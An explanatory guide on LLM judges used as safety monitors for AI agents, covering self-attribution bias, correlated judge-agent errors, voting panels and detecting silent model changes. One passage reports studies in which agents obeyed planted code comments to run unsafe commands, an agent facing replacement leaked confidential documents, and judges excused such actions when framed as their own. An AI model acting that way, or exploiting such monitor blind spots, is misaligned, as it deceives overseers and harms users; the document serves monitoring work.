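The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and presented each action in three ways. In the baseline, a user submitted the action for review in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own last message and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

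One set of actions came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The models rated each patch for correctness, and the researchers measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones.

The measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5's results on its own patches were as follows.

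| How GPT-5 saw its patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by a user in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| As its own previous turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| Written and rated in the same turn | 0.89 | 11% |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches, so the two sets of ratings now overlap more. A stricter threshold would therefore not restore the original performance.

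Other tests were closer to safety monitoring. In one, the researchers planted comments in code repositories telling the model to do something insecure, such as run unsafe shell commands, and kept the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In another test, an agent that was about to be replaced could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as Claude's own action. The opposite reversal also happened, but five to ten times less often.

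#### Labels and reasoning

Telling the model explicitly who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named that model as the author, named another model or gave no author. Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered much more.

Studies disagree about how authorship labels affect a judge. Chae and colleagues found that calling a selection of story ingredients "your own" rather than "another language model's" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it. Ansari and colleagues found that showing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. Judging story ingredients is more subjective than reviewing a patch, so labels may matter more there. The simplest precaution is to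 leave authorship out of the judge's prompt.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about risky code and found no consistent reduction in self-attribution bias. The results for self-preference are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned before the verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their substitute answers, reasoning helped in some cases and made Qwen models more biased in others.

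#### Why a standard test set can hide the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches written by GPT-5, and Sonnet's AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own. A developer who ran only that kind of test would expect an AUROC of 0.99 but might get 0.89 once the monitor began rating its own work.

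The bias also appeared in some material by other authors, a set of 200 prewritten scenarios about phishing emails, fake virus warnings and similar hazards. But a fixed test set won't reliably reveal it, so the test needs fresh output from the model the judge will monitor.

The study's tasks were short, only the SWE-bench patches came with an objective measure of the truth, and its models are more than a year old by late 2026. Still, an operator needn't wait for better evidence before sending the action to the judge in a new conversation, as material for review, because doing so adds little cost. Asking a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation could make the monitor worse at catching harm, though it may cost less because the provider can reuse text it has already processed.

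Auto mode already sends its judge a stripped-down record of the session, which should avoid much of this bias if the record doesn't present the agent's commands as the judge's own earlier turns. Even in a fresh conversation, the judge may favour familiar text.

### A test an operator can run

An operator can test the judge for favouritism by giving it harmful items from the monitored agent and from an agent in another model family. The people who label the items shouldn't know which agent produced them. The operator can match each of the monitored agent's items with one from the other agent of the same category and severity, so that the items compared are of equal true quality. The monitored agent's items should be genuine output from the version now in use.

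The operator's judge and at least two judges unrelated to either agent then score every item. Each item goes to each judge in a new conversation, with the same rubric and no mention of the author. Setting each judge's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless items makes their miss rates comparable.

The figures in this example are invented. Each agent contributes 200 harmful items.

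| Judge | Monitored agent's items missed | Other agent's items missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the monitored agent | 36 (18%) | 16 (8%) | 10 points |
| Unrelated judge 1 | 28 (14%) | 20 (10%) | 4 points |
| Unrelated judge 2 | 24 (12%) | 20 (10%) | 2 points |

The same-family judge misses 10 points more of the monitored agent's harmful items than of the other agent's. But the unrelated judges also miss more of them, by 3 points on average, so those items are probably a little harder to catch. The estimate of favouritism is what remains:

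extra miss rate = (18% − 8%) − 3% = 7 percentage points.

With 50 harmful actions a day, that would mean three or four additional misses every day.

Even with 200 items from each agent, the estimate has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 15 points, which includes zero, if all the verdicts are treated as independent. The true interval is usually narrower because the judges score the same items and tend to find the same ones difficult. The operator can calculate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of the items with replacement, keeping all three verdicts on each item together, and recomputing the estimate each time.

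A positive result may mean that the judge favours the agent's style, or that it misses the same problems as the agent. To separate self-preference from family preference, the operator can add a different model from the agent's family as a judge. If only the agent's own model is lenient, the other model may be good enough. If both are lenient, the operator should look at other families.

The operator should still choose a judge by its miss rate on the monitored agent's harmful items, not by the size of its bias. In the example, the second unrelated judge misses 12% of these items and the same-family judge misses 18%, so switching makes sense. If the unrelated judge had missed 25%, the operator would do better to keep the biased one.

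If the monitor collects its verdict inside the agent's conversation, the operator should also score the monitored agent's items in that format and compare the results with those from new conversations. This needs no extra labels. At one cent per verdict, the judge's price in the earlier pricing example, three judges can score all 400 items for $12, so the operator can afford to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the judge. If the agent changes, the test also needs newly labelled items.

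## Estimating how often the judge and the monitored model fail together

A judge with no bias towards the monitored model can still miss its failures, because it may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes a customer table called `orders_old`, wrongly taking it for a leftover from testing. A judge that reads the name the same way will approve the command. The operator therefore needs to estimate

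unseen failures = P(monitored model fails) × P(judge misses, given that failure).

Suppose the monitored model fails on 2% of its outputs and the judge misses 10% of failures overall. If their errors are independent, 0.2% of outputs are undetected failures. If the judge instead misses half of this model's failures, the share is 1%. At 100,000 outputs a day, that is 1,000 undetected failures instead of 200.

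The best way to estimate the judge's miss rate on these failures is to test it on the agent's own failures, labelled by people and found without the judge's help. An operator with a new agent may have very few of them. Researchers have studied shared errors using other data, mostly by comparing how models answer exam questions or choose between two replies. One of their datasets concerns safety, but none of the studies below measured misses in a deployed monitor.

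### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 95% of items, their error consistency is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72. Error consistency is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail on the same items.

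With an observed agreement of 0.95, both models are wrong on 7.5% of items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Each model is therefore wrong on three-quarters of the items the other gets wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into two parts. They had pairs of models check the same false claims, but the formula works equally well for harmful actions. If the models wrongly accept them at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

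both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. The table applies this to an agent that mistakes 2% of harmful actions for safe ones and a judge that mistakes 10% of them.

| Share of the agent's errors that the judge repeats | Both wrong | Correlation | Error consistency |
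|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Here, a correlation as low as 0.19 means five times as many unseen failures as independence would predict. Even a judge that repeats every one of the agent's errors has a correlation of only 0.43, because it also makes many errors of its own. When the agent rarely fails, an operator should look at the share in the left-hand column and be suspicious of a low correlation.

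Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found two faults in error consistency. It counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. It also ignores the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models count as disagreeing although their probabilities are almost identical.

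Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula but calculates agreement differently. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

observed agreement = average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option).

For the two nearly identical models, this gives 0.50. If one model gives an answer a probability of 99% and the other gives it 51%, their top answers match, but the agreement is only 0.51. CAPA calculates the expected agreement by taking the average probability that each model gives to the right answer and spreading the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

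A judge that answers only "safe" or "harmful" can be wrong in only one way on each item, so CAPA computed without probabilities gives the same result as error consistency. CAPA is more useful when the judge has to choose among several categories of harm.

### How similarity affects a judge's marks

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges are more generous to models like themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves.

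After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine judges. They needed this control because accurate models deserve higher marks and may also resemble a capable judge more closely. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama had scored 51%.

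The study can't prove that similarity causes the generous marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. All the evidence is about correctness, so the effect on a safety judge could be larger or smaller.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* how shared mistakes can distort a judge's marks. They used one model, the judge, to grade others by treating its answers as the answer key. A wrong answer therefore counted as right if the judge had chosen it too, and a right answer counted as wrong if the judge had chosen a different one. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

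A real judge can look for faults in a reply without producing its own, so it doesn't have to work like an answer key. But if it compares the agent's action with what it would have done, an operator with a strong judge and a weaker agent will tend to underestimate the agent's failures. A weak judge monitoring a strong agent would raise more false alarms for the same reason. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of judge and model on items with known answers.

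An estimate of shared errors has to account for question difficulty, because even unrelated models will both fail on very hard questions. A shared failure on an easy question is more likely to reveal a common blind spot. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how likely two models are to fail together on each question given its difficulty. It then counts joint failures beyond that expected rate, giving more weight to those on easy questions.

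They calculated the measure for 18 models on biology and psychology questions and had three of the models judge answers about law and business. The more failures a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers was (rank correlation 0.51). An ordinary correlation coefficient barely predicted this reliability (0.06). The new measure also worked on mathematics problems, though slightly less well (0.44).

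Before collecting any failures, an operator could screen candidate judges by giving each candidate, the agent and several other models the same easy tasks and checking the results with a program. A candidate is probably a poor choice if it often fails the same tasks as the agent when the other models pass them. A candidate that passes this screening still needs testing on harmful items.

### Shared errors in newer models

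More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

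Those models are all obsolete by late 2026, but newer ones mostly follow the trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares three frontier judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five small open models at choosing the better of two replies. The test used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training.

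| Judges | Accuracy, general | Error correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier judges | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |

The safety pairs are the closest evidence here to harm detection, though choosing between two replies is a different task from deciding whether a single action is dangerous. On these pairs, the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the open models, and their errors were much more strongly correlated.

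Some results don't fit the trend. Three Gemini judges had a correlation of 0.42 on the general pairs but only 0.32 on the safety pairs, hardly more than the open models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, the weaker open models shared the most failures and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others. However, that comparison didn't adjust for how often each model failed, and models that fail more often share more failures by chance.

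Stronger models can fail together less often than weaker ones even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer mistakes. With the average figures for the general pairs, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a joint error rate of about 5% for two frontier judges and about 16% for two open models. But when one frontier judge is wrong, another would repeat the mistake about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open models. Replacing both the agent and the judge with stronger models may therefore reduce unseen failures, even though the judge would catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes. But on the safety pairs, where the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate, the same calculation gives a joint error rate of about 21% for two frontier judges and about 19% for two open models.

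Using a judge from a different company may not reduce shared failures much. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini judges.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the same idea on 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong. An operator who switches companies to get a more independent judge can easily lose the benefit if the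 new judge is less accurate.

Using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on their text, reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% at matched acceptance rates. Almost all of this improvement came about because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between the two models as the errors in the text.

### Adding more judges

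Some operators use several judges and take a vote. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then *k* judges provide about as much information as

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair.

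The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for the difficulty of the items. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. On three other tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An operator needs labelled items to identify the best judge, but would need the same items to check the panel.

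The effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. This suggests that the low number wasn't just due to ambiguous pairs, where the judges may have had good reasons to disagree with the human majority. Kohli also tried changing the prompt and using more sophisticated voting methods, but neither solved the problem. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

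The effective number doesn't show how often every judge in a panel fails at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, no calculation based only on pairs can determine that rate. Suppose three judges each miss 10 out of 100 harmful actions, and any two of them have 4 misses in common. All three may miss the same 4 actions, or each pair may share a different 4, in which case at least one judge catches each action.

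| | All three miss the same 4 | Each pair shares a different 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two judges | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Missed if one flag raises an alarm | 4 | 0 |
| Missed if two flags are needed | 4 | 12 |

An operator therefore has to count the joint misses on labelled items, using the voting rule that the monitor will apply. The miss rate is lowest when any single judge can raise an alarm, but this rule also raises more false alarms. Three judges with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could together flag up to 3% of harmless actions, or about 3,000 a day in the running example.

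Joint failures were more common than expected from pairwise correlations. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

The format of a test can also hide joint failures. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all of them failed the same 10 questions. An agent usually has to work out what to do without a list of options, so an operator who measures shared errors with a multiple-choice test may underestimate them.

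### Errors that every judge shares

If all the judges in a panel make the same error, comparing their scores can't reveal it. Suppose three judges rate an action's harmfulness at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The true value could be 0.25, which would make the scores nearly right, or 0.90, which would make them all far too low, and the differences between the scores would be the same either way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistic calculated from judges' scores alone can separate the true value from an error that all the judges share. They treat each score as the true value plus an error. Adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

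They also show what averaging can achieve. If each judge's error consists of a shared part and an independent part of its own, the average of *J* judges has

error variance = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part / *J*).

Adding judges shrinks only the individual part of the error. Disagreement between judges also comes from that part, so a panel can agree closely while its average is badly wrong.

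To find an error that all the judges share, an operator needs evidence from outside the panel of judges, such as human labels. A single stronger model is a weak substitute. Afrin and Shihab show that if it is used as the reference, its random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They suggest combining two references that work in different ways, such as an exact check by a program and a judge outside the panel. For an agent that manages a database, the program could check whether any tables have disappeared.

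Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without any labels, that models share some errors. They asked models separately about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could prove between 2% and 11%.

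An operator could ask the judge and the agent separately whether an action follows the policy and whether it violates the policy. A model that contradicts itself has made an error, but the check can't detect a model that answers both questions wrongly, because its answers are consistent. Judges trained to be consistent will mostly make errors of this kind, so finding no contradictions would be little reassurance.

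### When a panel still helps

It is still useful to involve a person when judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when at least one dissented. An operator with few reviewers could send them the split votes first, as long as the reviewers also check a sample of the unanimous ones.

Panels work best when their members are about equally accurate and fail on different items. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and found that the majority vote was, on average, less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models could outvote it. But when the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three separate answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The advantage was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, on mathematics problems where the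 models' errors were more correlated.

Adding small open models to a frontier panel may also help. In Hossain and colleagues' study, frontier judges shared few errors with open ones. Combining six frontier judges with five open ones raised the effective number on the safety pairs from 1.96 to 3.11, and the accuracy of the vote from 67.3% to 71.3%, or 12 more correct answers out of 300. On the general pairs, however, the mixed panel was less accurate (91.5%) than the three-judge panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%).

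In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose diverse panels without labels. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. Answers with similar patterns of text compress better together. They compared this saving with the saving for the same answers after shuffling, to remove the effects of length and common characters.

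Models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks in the study, though the link was modest. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict these shared errors once the researchers accounted for differences in structure. Five-model panels chosen for high diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than panels of equal ability, but only slightly more right ones, so much of the gain came from votes with no majority. That could still be valuable for a safety monitor if the operator sends those cases to a person. The study covered benchmark questions and leaves agents for future work.

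Giving similar judges less weight had little effect in Kuai and colleagues' test. With three judges, a simple majority was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adjusting for shared errors as well raised it to 88.2%. Most operators will probably gain more from measuring each judge's accuracy than from modelling how the judges' errors are related.

### When one update changes both models

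Any estimate of shared errors applies to two particular models, and a provider can replace both. For example, an operator might have used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge through the Gemini API. Since December 1, 2026, Google has sent requests for both names to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the same model is now both agent and judge. The operator's earlier estimate no longer applies because it was for the two original models.

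No published study appears to have measured how such a change affects a monitor, so the size of the effect has to be inferred. The closest evidence is Chen's comparison, in which errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between separate answers from the same model. If the agent and the judge were each wrong 10% of the time, raising the correlation from 0.42 to 0.80 would increase the share of the agent's errors that the judge repeats from 48% to 82%.

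The effect on a real monitor may well be smaller, because reviewing an action is a different task from choosing it, and the judge has its own prompt and may see different evidence. The new model may also fail less often. If the agent's failure rate fell from 2% to 1% while the judge's miss rate on those failures rose from 48% to 82%, missed failures would still fall slightly, from 0.96% to 0.82% of outputs. But self-preference could make the judge more lenient than shared mistakes alone would.

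Kuai and colleagues warn that estimates of shared errors can become outdated as providers change their models and training methods. The paper recommends repeating the audit for new versions. An operator should discard the old estimate as soon as either model changes. If the judge's and the agent's model names now lead to the same model, it is safest to assume, until tests show otherwise, that the judge will repeat most of the agent's mistakes.

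Shared equipment can also make both models fail at once. One of Anthropic's server faults in 2025 corrupted some outputs of both Sonnet 4 and two Opus models, so an operator with a Sonnet agent and an Opus judge could have had a faulty agent and a faulty judge at the same time. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens in a monitor, but a simple model that Chen uses shows why even rare events matter. If a common fault makes both models fail with probability π, and their errors are otherwise independent, then

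unseen failures = π + (1 − π) × P(agent fails) × P(judge misses).

With the original rates of 2% and 10%, a shared fault that affects one output in a thousand raises undetected failures from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Adding judges on the same equipment wouldn't reduce the extra 0.1%, because the fault would affect them too.

An operator can limit both risks by hosting the judge or running it on a different provider's equipment, so that one company's update or fault can't affect both models. The two may still share many errors from training, as the comparisons between companies suggest. If the judge and the agent must come from the same provider, the operator can pin both to fixed versions and upgrade them at different times. It can then test the new agent with a judge it already knows, and later test the new judge on failures people have already labelled.

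## Detecting that a hosted judge has changed

Providers don't announce every change to a model, so an operator who uses a hosted judge needs a way to detect changes without access to the model itself. The usual approach is to record how the model typically answers a fixed set of short prompts, then test regularly whether new answers still fit that record, called a fingerprint. Researchers developed these methods for hosted models in general, and none of the studies below measured a safety judge's miss rate before and after a change.

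### Why repeating a prompt isn't enough

An operator who sends the judge the same borderline command every morning may get "block" one day and "allow" the next, even if the model hasn't changed. Language models normally pick each word at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. A judge that gives "block" a probability of 51% and "allow" 49% will give different answers in about half of all pairs of attempts. Matching answers are also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. If an update lowered the probability of "block" from 99% to 90%, the old and new versions would still agree 89% of the time.

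Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most probable token, but some variation remains. The provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives slightly different probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around a steady average.

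An operator therefore has to collect many answers from each period and check whether they differ by more than this ordinary variation.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them, along with the token the model picked. Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, sends "x", asks for one token in reply and records these numbers. With ten samples from each of two periods, it averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods over all *n* tokens:

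*S* = (1 / *n*) × Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|.

Suppose only two tokens appear. The first token's average log probability falls from −0.1 to −0.3, or from a probability of about 90% to 74%. The second token's average log probability rises from −2.4 to −1.4. Then *S* = (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6.

To test whether 0.6 is unusual, the method shuffles the 20 samples into two random groups of ten, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an *S* of at least 0.6, the p-value is 0.003.

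The researchers tested the method on five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method distinguishes the altered versions from the original.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
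| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (comparing full answers) | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its price. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves and filled it with small changes, which suits a sensitive method. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing detected deletions reliably only when about half the weights were missing. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that alters a model very little.

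The main obstacle is that many APIs don't return the probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, but only 164 returned probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that OpenAI's API rejects requests for probabilities from some GPT-5 models with the message that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

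### Finding prompts that leave the model undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, then at temperature *T*

P(higher-scoring token) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*d* / *T*)].

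With an exact tie, *d* is 0 and each token appears half the time. If an update changes the weights slightly and moves *d* to 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the model picks the higher-scoring token 99.995% of the time. The same change would have no visible effect if one token had been well ahead from the start.

The operator finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Fifty further samples of each border input serve as the reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the shares of the answers have moved:

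distance = ½ × Σ |share in the reference − share now|.

A prompt that used to split evenly and now always gets the same answer has a distance of 0.5. Three samples of an evenly split prompt will all match by chance one time in four, and this will happen to all five prompts at once in about one check in 1,000. Hourly checks would then produce about nine false alarms a year, so an operator should wait for the shift to persist before concluding that the judge has changed.

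In tests on altered open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and running a full check every hour cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, comparing full answers, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). An operator has to search on the exact endpoint the judge uses, because results can differ between hosts of the same model. An earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon's Bedrock. The researchers then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The host Together AI had publicly logged one of these changes, in which it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

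The method is harder to use on the newest models. Developers can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, so it may reason before it answers a probe, and Anthropic also tells them to leave out the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Model guidance* states that GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, although OpenAI lets developers turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra. If the API also hides the reasoning, the operator can't see the first token the model produced. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway, OpenRouter ignores any temperature setting for that model, so an operator could believe that the probes run at temperature zero when they don't.

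### Comparing many ordinary answers

An operator can also compare large samples of normal output. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed the best-known version, Model Equality Testing, in 2025. It scores the similarity of two answers by how many positions match, and then calculates

difference = similarity within the old answers + similarity within the new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new,

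where each term is an average over pairs of answers. If nothing has changed, the difference should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues used the method to compare commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models with the original weights. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites their finding that 11 of 31 endpoints gave statistically different answers.

The method costs more because it needs whole answers, which were 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts in Chauvin and colleagues' tests. The extra cost matters to a researcher who watches hundreds of endpoints, but hardly to an operator whose judge costs $1,000 a day, as in the earlier pricing example. Longer answers can also reveal changes that don't affect the first token, such as a new length limit.

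For current reasoning models, the most practical test may be the one that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed to catch resellers who substitute cheaper models. It uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong habits in such choices, and these habits differ from model to model. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt as a reference and later collects 50 new ones. For each prompt, a standard test compares the counts:

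χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

This gives five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅, which the method combines into

*T* = average of tan[π × (½ − *p*)].

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.001 adds about 318. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, so a strong shift on a single prompt can be enough to trigger an alarm.

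To evaluate a test for model changes, Miao and colleagues replaced each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each of the others. They turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. The average combined p-value was below 0.005 for all 240 substitutions, including those between successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. They always swapped the whole model, so the results don't show whether the test would detect light retraining of the same model.

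Bruckner's similar test uses one-word answers and about 120 requests. At the threshold where it wrongly rejects a genuine model as often as it wrongly accepts a different one, each error rate is 10.6%, which is too high for a daily alarm. The test also doesn't cover models that always reason before answering.

Any test that an operator keeps repeating will eventually give a false alarm. An hourly test at the usual 5% significance level would give about 438 a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the moment of change, in which fewer false alarms usually mean slower detection. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours. The system compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and raises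 an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version, lower numerical precision and new serving software at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also used log-probability tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They queried each one hourly for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared every window of 24 samples with the next. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

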